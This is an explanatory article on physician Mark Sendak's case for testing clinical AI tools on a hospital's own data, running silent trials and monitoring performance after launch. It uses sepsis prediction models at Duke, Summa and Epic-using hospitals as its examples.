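# Mark Sendak on local validation and ongoing monitoring of clinical AI tools

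## Who Mark Sendak is and what he asks of hospitals

Mark Sendak is a US physician and data scientist who has worked on AI tools for hospitals for more than a decade. He argues that a hospital should test each tool on its own patients before staff rely on it, and should keep measuring its performance afterwards. A clinical AI tool is software that uses a model learned from data to inform patient care. A typical one reads the electronic health record (EHR) and warns a nurse or doctor that a patient may soon get worse.

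Sendak set out his position in 2024, in written answers to the Senate Finance Committee after testifying before it on 8 February. He asks hospitals to first run a clinical AI tool on their historical data and check the output against what happened to the patients. The hospital then holds a silent trial, in which the tool runs on current patients' data as it would in real use, but nobody bases care on the output. If clinicians then start to use the tool, the hospital monitors its performance for as long as they use it.

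Sendak wants a tool to meet a performance threshold at each step before the hospital continues. The company behind the tool would advise the hospital on what level of performance justifies a silent trial, use in patient care, and continued use. He gave the senators no figures for these thresholds. Without a threshold, a hospital can go through all three steps and never find a reason to stop. He also wants hospitals to publish some of the results from every step and to report any significant later change in performance to an outside body that would collect such reports nationwide.

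Sendak gave his reasons in a reply to Senator John Thune, who had asked about technical support for hospitals. He wrote that an AI product's performance can vary a great deal between hospitals and can change over time, because it depends on IT systems, how staff work, who the patients are and which diseases are common locally. If he is right, good results elsewhere are weak evidence of how a product will perform at a particular hospital, so the hospital needs its own test. A year later, that test would be weak evidence of current performance. Sendak cited no measurements for either claim in the reply, so the case for his three steps depends on what other studies have found.

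He asks hospitals to test even the tools that come from academic medical centres like the one where he made his name. "You don't know which model is better performing until you test it," he said in Fierce Healthcare's *Vega Health licenses AI models from Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation*.

### From Duke to Vega Health

Sendak studied mathematics and health policy before he finished his medical training. He then spent over ten years at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, a group at Duke University in Durham, North Carolina, that builds new technology with the clinicians who will use it. Sendak told senators in his *Written Testimony* that by early 2024 the institute had developed and put into use more than 20 AI tools for clinical care.

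Few other hospitals could do the same. In 2018 a mentor asked Sendak how to get AI "out of the ivory tower", and in 2021 he helped launch the Health AI Partnership, which collects good practice from hospitals and shares it. He developed it with leaders from Duke Health, Mayo Clinic, UC Berkeley and the law firm DLA Piper, according to CAP Today's *Company increases access to AI innovations developed by health care professionals* (2026). By the time of the hearing it was working with 20 organisations. Its staff interviewed hospital leaders, ran workshops on real cases and wrote guides to practical questions, such as how to evaluate a product built by someone else.

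Healthcare Innovation's *Vega Health to Help Health Systems Vet, Commercialize AI Solutions* (2025) reported the launch of Sendak's company, Vega Health, in October 2025. Vega tests AI tools on a hospital's own patient data and monitors them after purchase, so he now sells the kind of service he recommends.

### Sepsis Watch

Sepsis Watch, which checks Duke's emergency patients for early signs of sepsis, is the tool that most shaped Sendak's thinking. He was its first project manager, and Fierce Healthcare's *Vega Health launches out of stealth* describes the work as one of his formative experiences.

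The CDC (2022), the US public health agency, defines sepsis as the body's extreme response to an infection. Without timely treatment, it can quickly damage tissue and organs. About 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or leave for hospice care. Treatment is fairly standard, but noticing the condition and completing every step on time is hard. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes care at Duke University Hospital before it introduced the tool. Of 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department between March and August 2018, only 51% received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within the recommended three hours.

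Duke had already tried automatic alerts for patients who were getting worse, but the alerts wore out staff and did not improve outcomes. So when clinicians proposed a sepsis project in October 2015, the team gave as much attention to who would receive the warnings as to the model that would produce them.

The model uses 86 variables from the EHR. Some, such as age and existing illnesses, stay fixed during a visit, while vital signs, laboratory results and drugs given change from hour to hour. Once an hour, a neural network designed for sequences of measurements estimates the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours, on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate set of rules runs every five minutes and identifies patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis.

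Some of the model's inputs depend on what staff do, such as whether a clinician has ordered a lactate test or given antibiotics, which doctors often do because they already suspect sepsis. The definition of sepsis that the model was trained to predict also depends on what staff do. Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, counted a patient as septic only if the patient had at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body, some evidence of organ failure and an order for a blood culture, so a patient whose doctor never ordered the culture could not count as a case. Such a model might well behave differently in a hospital where doctors order these tests sooner, later or for everyone.

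The output goes to a small central team of rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. A nurse sees the emergency patients on a tablet, with black cards for those who meet the sepsis criteria and red cards for those at high risk. The nurse calls the emergency doctor about each one. The patient moves to a treatment list only if the doctor agrees, and the nurse then tracks which items of care are done and which are overdue. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and about 7 more were at high risk.

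Duke took the tool through a version of the three steps that Sendak later presented to the senators. After tests on past records, the software ran on live data for the first time in a three-month silent period. The team had to reconcile changes in how the data were formatted, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay to see whether the alarm threshold made sense. They were told to contact the treating team if a patient they were reviewing needed immediate help, so the trial was not completely silent. The first live version also lacked one component of the model that Bedoya and colleagues had tested, a statistical method for filling the gaps between irregular measurements. Sendak and colleagues report that leaving it out reduced performance only slightly. Still, the nurses received slightly different software from the version tested on past records, and a silent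 trial is a good way to find out whether such a difference matters.

Sepsis Watch went live on 5 November 2018. From then on, one web page tracked whether the data feeds were working and another showed daily and weekly averages of the model's inputs and outputs. Duke extended the tool to its two community hospitals in June 2019. Valan and colleagues later tested the model at Summa Health, a separate health system, according to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. The original project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting time from students and trainees.

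The 2020 study states that it has no results on whether patients did better. Sendak told the senators that Duke had "dramatically improved the quality of sepsis care" with the system, but he cited an article in *The Wall Street Journal*, which is weak support for such a large claim.

The Duke team worked with regulatory officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic medical device. FDA clearance, used loosely here to cover several routes to market, is permission from the US Food and Drug Administration to sell a medical device. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes one common route, in which the maker has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Some clinical software needs no clearance, because US law does not treat a program as a device if it meets four criteria, one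 of which is that clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Sepsis alerts are now a poor example of exempt software, because FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists software that detects sepsis and alerts staff among its examples of devices. The distinction between devices and exempt software matters less for Sendak's purposes, because either kind can reach a hospital without anyone having measured how it performs on that hospital's patients.

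### Reading the results of a test

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis tool on the records of 1,000 past patients, of whom 100 had sepsis. The tool flags 80 of those 100 and also flags 90 patients who did not have sepsis.

| | Had sepsis | Did not have sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. The nurse sees only the 170 flagged patients, and just 80 of them, or 47%, have sepsis, even though the sensitivity and specificity both sound good. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), which the nurse can use to judge how often an alarm justifies a telephone call.

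All three figures depend on where the hospital sets the alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but produces more false alarms. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold because it is calculated from the scores themselves. It is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A tool that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, so an AUROC of 0.88 would mean the tool ranks about 79,200 of them correctly.

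Bedoya and colleagues report that figure for the Sepsis Watch model on Duke admissions held back from training. They also report results at an alarm limit a hospital might use, an average of three an hour. At that limit, the model caught 10.5 of the 17.9 daily sepsis cases, a sensitivity of about 59%, with a median warning of five hours. Three alarms an hour is 72 a day, so the PPV was 10.5 out of 72, or about 15%, and roughly six in seven alarms were false even though the model had an AUROC of 0.88.

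Limiting the alarms also changes how the model compares with other methods. NEWS, a standard bedside warning score, was far behind the model, with an AUROC of 0.619 and about 3 cases caught a day. A random forest, an older and simpler kind of machine learning, caught 10.1 cases a day against the model's 10.5, even though its AUROC was clearly lower, at 0.836 against 0.88. Duke's clinical leaders prioritised PPV when they chose what to optimise, and that seems the right choice for a team of nurses with limited time.

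PPV falls when a condition is less common, so a hospital that buys a tool may not get the PPV another hospital reported. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis, a tool with the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 40 of them and raises 95 false alarms, and its PPV drops from 47% to 30%. Differences this large in sepsis rates are easy to find, even within one hospital. In the Duke data, sepsis developed in 19.0% of the admissions used to develop the original model but in only 6.4% of the emergency visits on which the team later tested it, because the second group included people who went home without being admitted.

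Drift is a change over time in patients, data or practice that can alter a tool's performance. For example, the hospital in the table might change the code its laboratory uses for lactate results, so that the tool can no longer find them and flags 60 of the 100 patients with sepsis instead of 80. The nurse's screen would show no error, and the shift might feel quieter with fewer flags. The hospital would find the 20 extra missed patients only if somebody later compared the flags with the diagnoses.

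## Testing a tool on local data before it is used

Sendak argues for testing tools locally because hospitals differ in ways that range from their IT systems to their disease rates, and each difference can impair a tool in a different way.

The IT problem is the most mundane. Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues recount in *Accelerating health system innovation* (2023) that Duke's engineers, while building a model to find patients at high risk of kidney failure, found 14 names in Duke's EHR for creatinine, a routine blood test of kidney function. A model that looks for only some of those names will treat results recorded under the others as missing. The next hospital will have its own list of names, which the company selling the tool is unlikely to know in advance.

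Differences in how staff work are harder to spot, because the data can look normal. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning in Health Care*, cite a model that other researchers tested at two academic medical centres. It predicted infection with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that infects the bowel and spreads easily in hospitals. Some of the variables most strongly associated with higher risk at one centre were associated with lower risk at the other. For example, one hospital might give an antibiotic mostly to very sick patients while another gives it to nearly everyone before surgery, so the same entry in the record would mean different things. The example covers only one infection at two centres, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

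Local disease rates change the PPV, as the earlier sepsis example showed. If prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, the general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The tool in that example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, had a PPV of 47% when 10% of patients had sepsis. If 2% have it, the PPV falls to 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%, and the number of false alarms the nurse gets for every true one rises from about one to about six.

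A hospital could do this calculation without testing the tool if it trusted the vendor's sensitivity and specificity, but researchers who have tested Epic's sepsis tool give good reasons not to trust those figures.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies the EHR to a large share of US hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

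In 2021 a University of Michigan team independent of Sendak published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alarm set at a score of 6 or higher, it flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis.

Much of the gap came from how the two groups defined success. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. On that definition, a warning that arrives just before the doctor orders antibiotics can count as a success, although it gives the doctor very little information. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and excluded scores generated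 after the clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. So the 2021 study is better evidence that a hospital should choose its own measure of success than of differences between hospitals.

Epic replied that a higher alarm threshold would be appropriate for doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also make the model miss more cases, and it already missed two thirds of them.

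A later study is stronger evidence for Sendak's claim because it applied the same tool and method to nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022 (University of Michigan IHPI, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to pick out among people who are already very sick. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the AUROC for each hospital, which ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the causes, but a buyer at the hospital with the lowest AUROC would have learned little from the result at the hospital with the highest.

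Vendors' figures are sometimes accurate and sometimes too high. Patel and colleagues pooled the published tests of several Epic models and found an AUROC of 0.79 for Epic's general deterioration score, almost exactly what Epic had reported. For the sepsis model, the pooled figure was 0.65, well below Epic's range. A hospital can't tell from the vendor's documents whether a model's reported figures are accurate.

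These results mostly concern the original version of Epic's model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, built with a different method, that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and it did better at every site. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

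All four systems had tuned the new version locally, but its performance still varied a lot. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so copying another hospital's setting could have been a serious mistake. The PPV at those settings ranged from 13% to 26%, and the sepsis rate alone would have been a poor guide to it. MetroHealth in Cleveland had a higher PPV than Michigan, 20% against 13%, despite a lower sepsis rate among the patients analysed, 1.8% against 4.1%. A lower sepsis rate would normally reduce the PPV, but MetroHealth's was higher because the tool's specificity was 96% there and only 83% in Michigan.

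An Epic spokesperson told Anuja Vaidya, a reporter for TechTarget, that the company already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally.

### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

Some of the best evidence against testing a tool at every site comes from Sendak's own group. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran Duke's sepsis model on 205,005 emergency visits from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a non-profit health system in Ohio. Although Duke had trained the model on its own patients from 2014 and 2015, the model's AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at Summa's four emergency departments, and the researchers concluded that it worked well there "with little variation".

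They gave more detail in a preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*. On a later set of Duke patients the model had scored 0.943, so it lost little or nothing in the move. It also performed about equally well for Black and White patients at the two largest departments. The PPV figures are less uniform:

| Emergency department | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV when the tool catches 60% of cases | Share of cases caught when PPV is 20% |
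|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.8% | 0.919 | 23.9% | 76.2% |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 0.906 | 23.1% | 70.9% |
| Green | 1.0% | 0.960 | 16.3% | 27.0% |
| Wadsworth | 1.9% | 0.928 | 20.1% | 61.2% |

Green, a stand-alone emergency department with little sepsis, had the highest AUROC and the lowest PPV. If Summa's managers required one alarm in five to be correct, the tool would catch about three quarters of the cases at Akron City and about a quarter at Green. "Little variation" fairly describes the AUROC, but it would mislead someone deciding how to use the tool at Green.

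The preprint's workload figures also need care. It gives an average of 7 alerts a day at Akron City for the setting in the last column. But about six patients a day developed sepsis there, and to catch 76% of them with a PPV of 20%, the tool would have to raise about 24 alerts a day. Another passage gives 29 a day for a similar setting, which is much more plausible. A manager who planned for 7 alerts a day would understaff the service.

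The researchers also had an interest in a good result. Valan and colleagues disclosed that Sendak had written software licensed to four companies, including Cohere Med, where three of his co-authors worked. He also held equity in Clinetic, another of the four. These ties don't make the result wrong, but a replication by people with no stake in the tool would carry more weight.

The study is evidence against assuming that models usually fail when they move to a new hospital. It weakens the case for testing much less, because Summa could not have known the result beforehand and would still have needed a separate alarm setting for Green. Hospitals could reasonably run a shorter test when a tool has already performed well at several unrelated hospitals. Sendak's answers to the senators do not include this exception, although he does want hospitals to scrutinize high-risk uses more closely.

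### What clearance and labels leave open

FDA clearance doesn't replace a local test, because reviewers assess the maker's evidence that a device is safe and effective for its intended use. In April 2024, for example, the agency authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a tool from Prenosis that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. A buyer still doesn't know how many alarms the tool will raise among its own patients, or whether its laboratory system will supply the inputs correctly.

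In the think-tank report *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman (2025) calls FDA review before sale necessary but not sufficient for AI, because some problems take time to appear. Sendak's argument for a test before launch is instead about place, since a tool could behave consistently for years and still suit one hospital better than another.

Labels are similarly limited as a guide to how well a tool will work in a particular hospital. Sendak told the Senate Finance Committee that Duke was the first to put Model Facts labels on AI tools, and he compared them to nutrition labels on food. He wants companies to disclose how they built a tool, what it is for, which data they trained it on, how it should fit into clinical work and how to check whether it might worsen health inequities. This information helps doctors avoid obvious misuse, such as using a tool for adults on a child. But a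 purchasing committee has to decide whether the tool will work well enough in its own hospital to be worth having, and any performance figures on the label normally come from somewhere else. Valan and colleagues attached a Model Facts sheet to their study with results from both Duke and Summa, but a third hospital could read it and still have to guess which of the two it resembles. Sendak asked the senators for both disclosure and local tests.

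Some researchers would give outside testers a bigger role. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* proposes laboratories that would test models and widely share reports on their performance. Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued instead, in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, that recurring local validation should replace external validation, with each hospital testing a tool before launch and again at regular intervals.

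Sendak's three steps are close to what Youssef and colleagues want, but he leaves some work to outsiders, such as auditing a hospital's tools and collecting reports of changes in performance. He also co-wrote the Summa study, which was a local validation for Summa but is an external one for other hospitals. Saying that local validation should "replace" external validation seems too strong, because a hospital choosing among five sepsis tools can use results from other sites to decide which one or two to test locally, as long as it doesn't treat those results as a substitute for the local test.

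### From past records to a silent trial

Before anyone runs the model, engineers have to match each input to the hospital's own records. They find all the local names for a lab test such as creatinine and check that the units and values make sense. This step catches errors that would otherwise look like flaws in the model, such as temperatures in Celsius going into software that expects Fahrenheit.

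The hospital can then run the tool on past patients without sending their records elsewhere. Sandhu and colleagues describe how Jefferson Health, another health system, tested Sepsis Watch using software that Duke supplied. The software ran on Jefferson's own computers, and the patient data stayed there.

Staff should decide what to count before they see any results, because the choice can change how accurate the tool appears. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results for the second version of Epic's model. When the researchers counted each hospital stay once, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%. When they counted every score the model produced, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. Counting by stay suits a hospital that wants to put each patient on a watch list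 once. Counting by score is closer to what a nurse would face if every high score set off an alarm.

Which patients the test leaves out also matters. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues followed that advice and had to exclude 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan, because those patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. The tool could not have given a reliable warning for any of them, and the AUROC doesn't reflect this.

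Next the hospital has to choose an alarm setting and decide whether the results are good enough to continue. The right setting depends on how many calls the nurses can make. In the Summa preprint, a very low setting would have raised 147 alerts a day at Akron City and caught nearly every case, but only about one alert in 47 would have been correct. A higher setting would have raised 29 alerts a day and caught 84% of cases, with about one alert in five correct and an average warning of just over four hours.

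Sendak wants the company to advise on the thresholds for moving on. This seems a weak point in his plan, since a company has an incentive to recommend a threshold that its product will pass. The hospital would do better to write down its own minimum first. It might require that the tool catch 80% of cases with no more than 30 alerts a day.

A tool that passes a test on past records can still fail on live ones. A record may list a laboratory result under the time a nurse drew the blood, even though the result reached the computer an hour later, so a test on old data can give the model information it would not have had in practice. A silent trial exposes this kind of error. It also lets clinicians review the patients the tool flags and judge whether a call would have been useful. Valan and colleagues recommend that hospitals wait for this review before choosing the alarm setting.

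A silent trial before launch may also be a hospital's only chance to get a clean measurement, because once staff act on the alarms, they change the outcomes that the hospital is trying to predict. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient never develops sepsis, nobody can tell whether the alert was false or the treatment worked, as Sendak and colleagues pointed out in 2019. Wong and colleagues faced this problem because the health systems they studied already relied on sepsis alerts and could not switch them off for a silent comparison.

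However, the trial has to last long enough to give a precise result. Green had 240 sepsis cases in two years, so a three-month trial there would include about 30. If the tool caught 24 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 61% to 92%. That is too wide to show whether the tool meets a threshold of 80%. A small site would need a longer trial, or would have to combine its results with those of similar sites, which would make them less specific to its own patients.

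Even a good silent trial can't show that patients will benefit, because nobody acts on the tool's output. Sandhu and colleagues report that Duke's compliance with a federal measure of sepsis treatment rose from 31% before Sepsis Watch to 64% afterwards. They call the result preliminary, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's effect from the effect of the nurses' calls, which began at the same time.

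Staff may also refuse to use an accurate tool. Duke once built one to identify heart attack patients who could safely stay out of intensive care. The intensive care unit wanted it, but the emergency doctors had to enter the data by hand and gained little from it. They told the team they did not need a "tool to tell them how to do their job", and overwhelmingly ignored it.

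## Monitoring after deployment and withdrawing tools that fail

A tool that passed every local test can still go wrong after a change that seems unrelated to it. In 2019 Sendak and colleagues gave three examples: a new drug, a new laboratory analyser and a new order set, which is a bundle of tests and treatments a doctor can order together. Each can change how the EHR labels the data the tool uses. If a hospital starts using a new antibiotic, a sepsis tool with a fixed list of drug names will count patients who received it as untreated. A new analyser may send its results under a new name or in different units. A new order set can change what an entry means. Once the hospital adds a lactate test to its standard orders for chest pain, a lactate order is no longer a reliable sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

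For *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2023), Kim, Boag and colleagues, including Sendak, interviewed 89 people, most of them from organisations in the Health AI Partnership, and heard about similar failures. One interviewee mentioned new formats for diagnosis codes and a switch between X-ray machines, and called such causes "very banal pedestrian stuff". *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes that such changes are easier to handle with some warning. If the laboratory tells the AI team before replacing an analyser, the team can match the new results to the tool's inputs in advance.

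### What to measure after launch

Sendak asked the senators for continuous monitoring but did not list what to measure. *Organizational Governance of AI*, a set of 2024 slides by Hasan and Sendak, gives the list his group at Duke used. The table below groups the list's main items and adds what a worse result could mean.

| | What the hospital records | What a worse result could mean |
|---|---|---|
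| Technical performance | Missing or outdated input data, the spread of scores, AUROC, sensitivity, PPV | A broken data feed, a change in patients, or successful prevention |
| Adoption by staff | How often staff open the tool, what they say in surveys | Too many false alarms, untrained new staff, a rival tool |
| Interventions | How many patients receive the recommended care on time | Too few staff, or doctors who disagree with the alarms |
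| Patient outcomes | Deaths, complications, transfers to intensive care | Sicker patients, worse care, or a tool that misses the right people |

A hospital needs all four. If the scores look normal but nurses have stopped opening the tool, retraining the model won't help. Interviewees told Kim and colleagues that use often declines because of staff turnover and newer tools, and one suggested asking half a dozen users whether they had alarm fatigue. Outcomes are the hardest to interpret because sepsis deaths could rise in a bad flu season, or fall because the hospital hired more nurses, even if the tool had no effect.

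Duke's group checks incoming data continuously, compares each model's AUROC with its training value monthly, quarterly or yearly, and reviews outcomes for most tools twice a year. Among the organisations Kim and colleagues studied, schedules ranged from continuous monitoring to one review every three years, which could let a fault last almost that long.

Accuracy can also take a long time to measure, since a hospital has to wait six months to learn whether a prediction of death within six months was right. Alarm counts can reveal a problem sooner. When Duke ran a silent trial of a sepsis model for children, the model raised 30 alarms a day instead of the expected 2, which was enough to show that something was wrong.

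### When treatment hides a correct warning

Better data feeds can't solve the other problem Sendak and colleagues raised in 2019, which is that a prevented case looks the same as a false alarm. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example now uses its tool on 1,000 similar patients. The tool flags 80 who would otherwise develop sepsis, and early treatment prevents it in 40 of them.

| | Without early treatment | With early treatment |
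|---|---|---|
| Flagged, developed sepsis | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, did not develop sepsis | 90 | 130 |
| Not flagged, developed sepsis | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, did not develop sepsis | 810 | 810 |
| Measured PPV | 47% | 24% |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The tool is just as good as before, but its measured PPV has halved. If the nurses and doctors prevented more cases, the measured PPV would fall further. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success.

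The hospital would see the same figures if the treatment did nothing and the tool had got worse. In that case, 60 of the 1,000 patients would have developed sepsis with or without treatment, and the tool would have caught 40 of them. A hospital may switch off good tools if it ignores prevention when PPV falls, but it will keep bad ones if it assumes that prevention explains every fall.

Sendak and colleagues also warned that retraining a model on data from after its launch can bias it in ways that are hard to detect. Suppose a hospital sets its alarm at a 50% risk of sepsis, and a group of patients has a 60% risk. Nurses call the doctors about these patients, the doctors treat them, and only 30% develop sepsis. A model retrained on those records will give similar patients a risk of 30% and stop flagging them. Without the calls, their sepsis rate will climb back towards 60%.

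Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) warn in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that trying to fix this by including treatment among the model's inputs can widen the gap between predictions and outcomes. Doctors tend to treat the patients who look sickest, so the model may associate treatment with higher risk. Sepsis Watch already has inputs of this kind, such as whether a patient has received antibiotics.

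Retraining can also make a model too pessimistic. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. A transplant patient with a predicted chance of 9% does not get ECMO and dies. After more such deaths, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients, even if ECMO has improved in the meantime.

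### Remedies from recent research

The cleanest remedy is to withhold the tool's output for a randomly chosen group of patients and measure its accuracy on them. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that a trial's control group gives an unbiased estimate, but using only those patients makes the result less certain, so it proposes a method that also uses the treated group. The ethical objection is harder to overcome. Ansari and colleagues point out that once clinicians rely on a tool, withholding its warnings may put patients at risk.

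*Just Trial Once* (2025) instead proposes running one trial and reusing the data. Suppose the trial tested an alarm limit of 0.6 and the hospital later wants to lower it to 0.5. The trial shows what happens to patients who scored above 0.6 when staff receive an alarm, and to patients who scored below 0.5 when they don't. But staff received no alarms about the patients in between, so the hospital needs assumptions to estimate how those patients would fare if staff did. It can check some consequences of those assumptions against the trial data, but it can't prove the assumptions.

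Ansari and colleagues offer a method that does not require withholding any warnings. The hospital estimates how many cases the tool has helped to prevent and adds them back:

true PPV = measured PPV + (prevented cases as a share of all patients ÷ flagged patients as a share of all patients)

In the example, this gives 0.235 + (0.04 ÷ 0.17), or 47%, the correct answer. The hospital estimates the prevented cases by comparing how many patients it treated before and after launch. If early treatments rose from 20 to 100 per thousand patients, and each lowers a patient's risk by 50 percentage points on average, the 80 extra treatments prevented 40 cases.

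In simulations where the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the measured PPV was off by about 65%, while the method's corrected figure stayed close to the truth. However, the correction depends heavily on the assumed effect of treatment. If the hospital in the example put the effect at 25 points instead of 50, it would calculate a PPV of 35%. The hospital might not find this mistake in its own records, because no test can confirm that it has accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also allows only one prediction per patient or visit, so it can't be applied directly to Sepsis Watch's hourly scores.

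*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes another approach, a test meant to show whether the model or something else caused a change in the data. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest a simpler check that is probably more useful for most hospitals, which is to record how often clinicians follow the tool's recommendations. If clinicians ignore most alarms, prevention can't explain a large fall in PPV.

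### What Sendak wants companies and hospitals to report

In his answers to the Senate Finance Committee, Sendak gives companies duties after launch besides advising on thresholds. They would give clinicians, patients and hospital leaders a way to report adverse events, and would regularly publish those events and what they did about them. A company that learned of a problem that could harm patients would have to warn users immediately.

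Hospitals would audit their tools periodically, with outside help if they wanted it, and publish part of the results. They would also tell the public which high-risk tools they use, in a form that answers patients' questions.

Sendak did not define which changes in performance are significant enough that hospitals would have to announce them. This is a serious gap because preventing cases can lower a tool's PPV. The hospital in the example might have to announce that its tool's PPV had halved because its staff had prevented 40 cases of sepsis. If the company had recommended a minimum PPV of 30%, the hospital would also have a reason to switch the tool off. A threshold for continued use needs a rule for checking whether treatment caused performance to fall below it.

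Adverse-event reports have a different weakness, because people rarely notice when a tool fails to raise an alarm. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a Duke white paper that Sendak did not write, points out that patients and families often spot harm early but usually can't see AI tools at work. Duke has added an AI flag to its safety reports. When a report carries the flag, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation. Somebody still has to suspect that AI played a part, so the flag can't replace an audit of the cases a tool missed.

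### Who decides to withdraw a tool

Decommissioning means withdrawing a tool from clinical use. It belongs to the last of the Health AI Partnership's eight decision points, which Kim and colleagues drew from their interviews:

1. Identify and prioritise a problem.
2. Work out what an AI product would need to help solve it.
3. Choose measures of success.
4. Design a new workflow.
5. Evaluate safety, effectiveness and equity before clinical use.
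6. Introduce the tool and train staff.
7. Monitor and maintain it.
8. Update or decommission it.

The partnership has also written 31 guides on particular topics. On the eighth point, interviewees said they would consider withdrawing a tool if it performed poorly, became unsafe, lost its funding or no longer had clinical value, or if a better one appeared. Many interviewees had never updated or withdrawn a model, so these were mostly intentions. "It is really hard to decommission things. Really, really hard," said one interviewee in an operational role.

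Published guidance has the same gap. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a 2024 review of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI, of which 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after launch.

Hasan and Sendak are clearest on who should decide. They give the decision to a governance committee, which considers the monitoring and audit plans, feedback from staff and affected patients, and the tool's impact. The committee also sets the monitoring thresholds, so it need not follow the company's advice. The department that uses the tool judges the clinical need, the cost and the burden on staff.

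The slides do not specify how far performance must fall before the committee acts. They quote someone in a clinical role at one institution who had faced the same problem: "Performance dropped by 5%. What should we do? No, that doesn't exist today."

Duke Health has had such a committee since January 2021. Its framework, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Oversight, divides a tool's life into four phases, and the committee reviews the tool between phases and at regular intervals during use. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*, reported that Duke was managing 52 models under this framework. *AEGIS* proposes a more automated system and contrasts its continuous tests for drift with Duke's periodic human review. Automatic tests should catch a change sooner, but someone would still have to work out whether a lower PPV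 meant that the tool was failing or that clinicians were preventing the events it predicted.

Sendak has written little about how to switch a tool off safely. An editorial he led, *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* (Sendak, Vidal and colleagues, 2023), includes decommissioning in the life cycle of AI software and briefly mentions downtime protocols, which are plans for care while software is unavailable.

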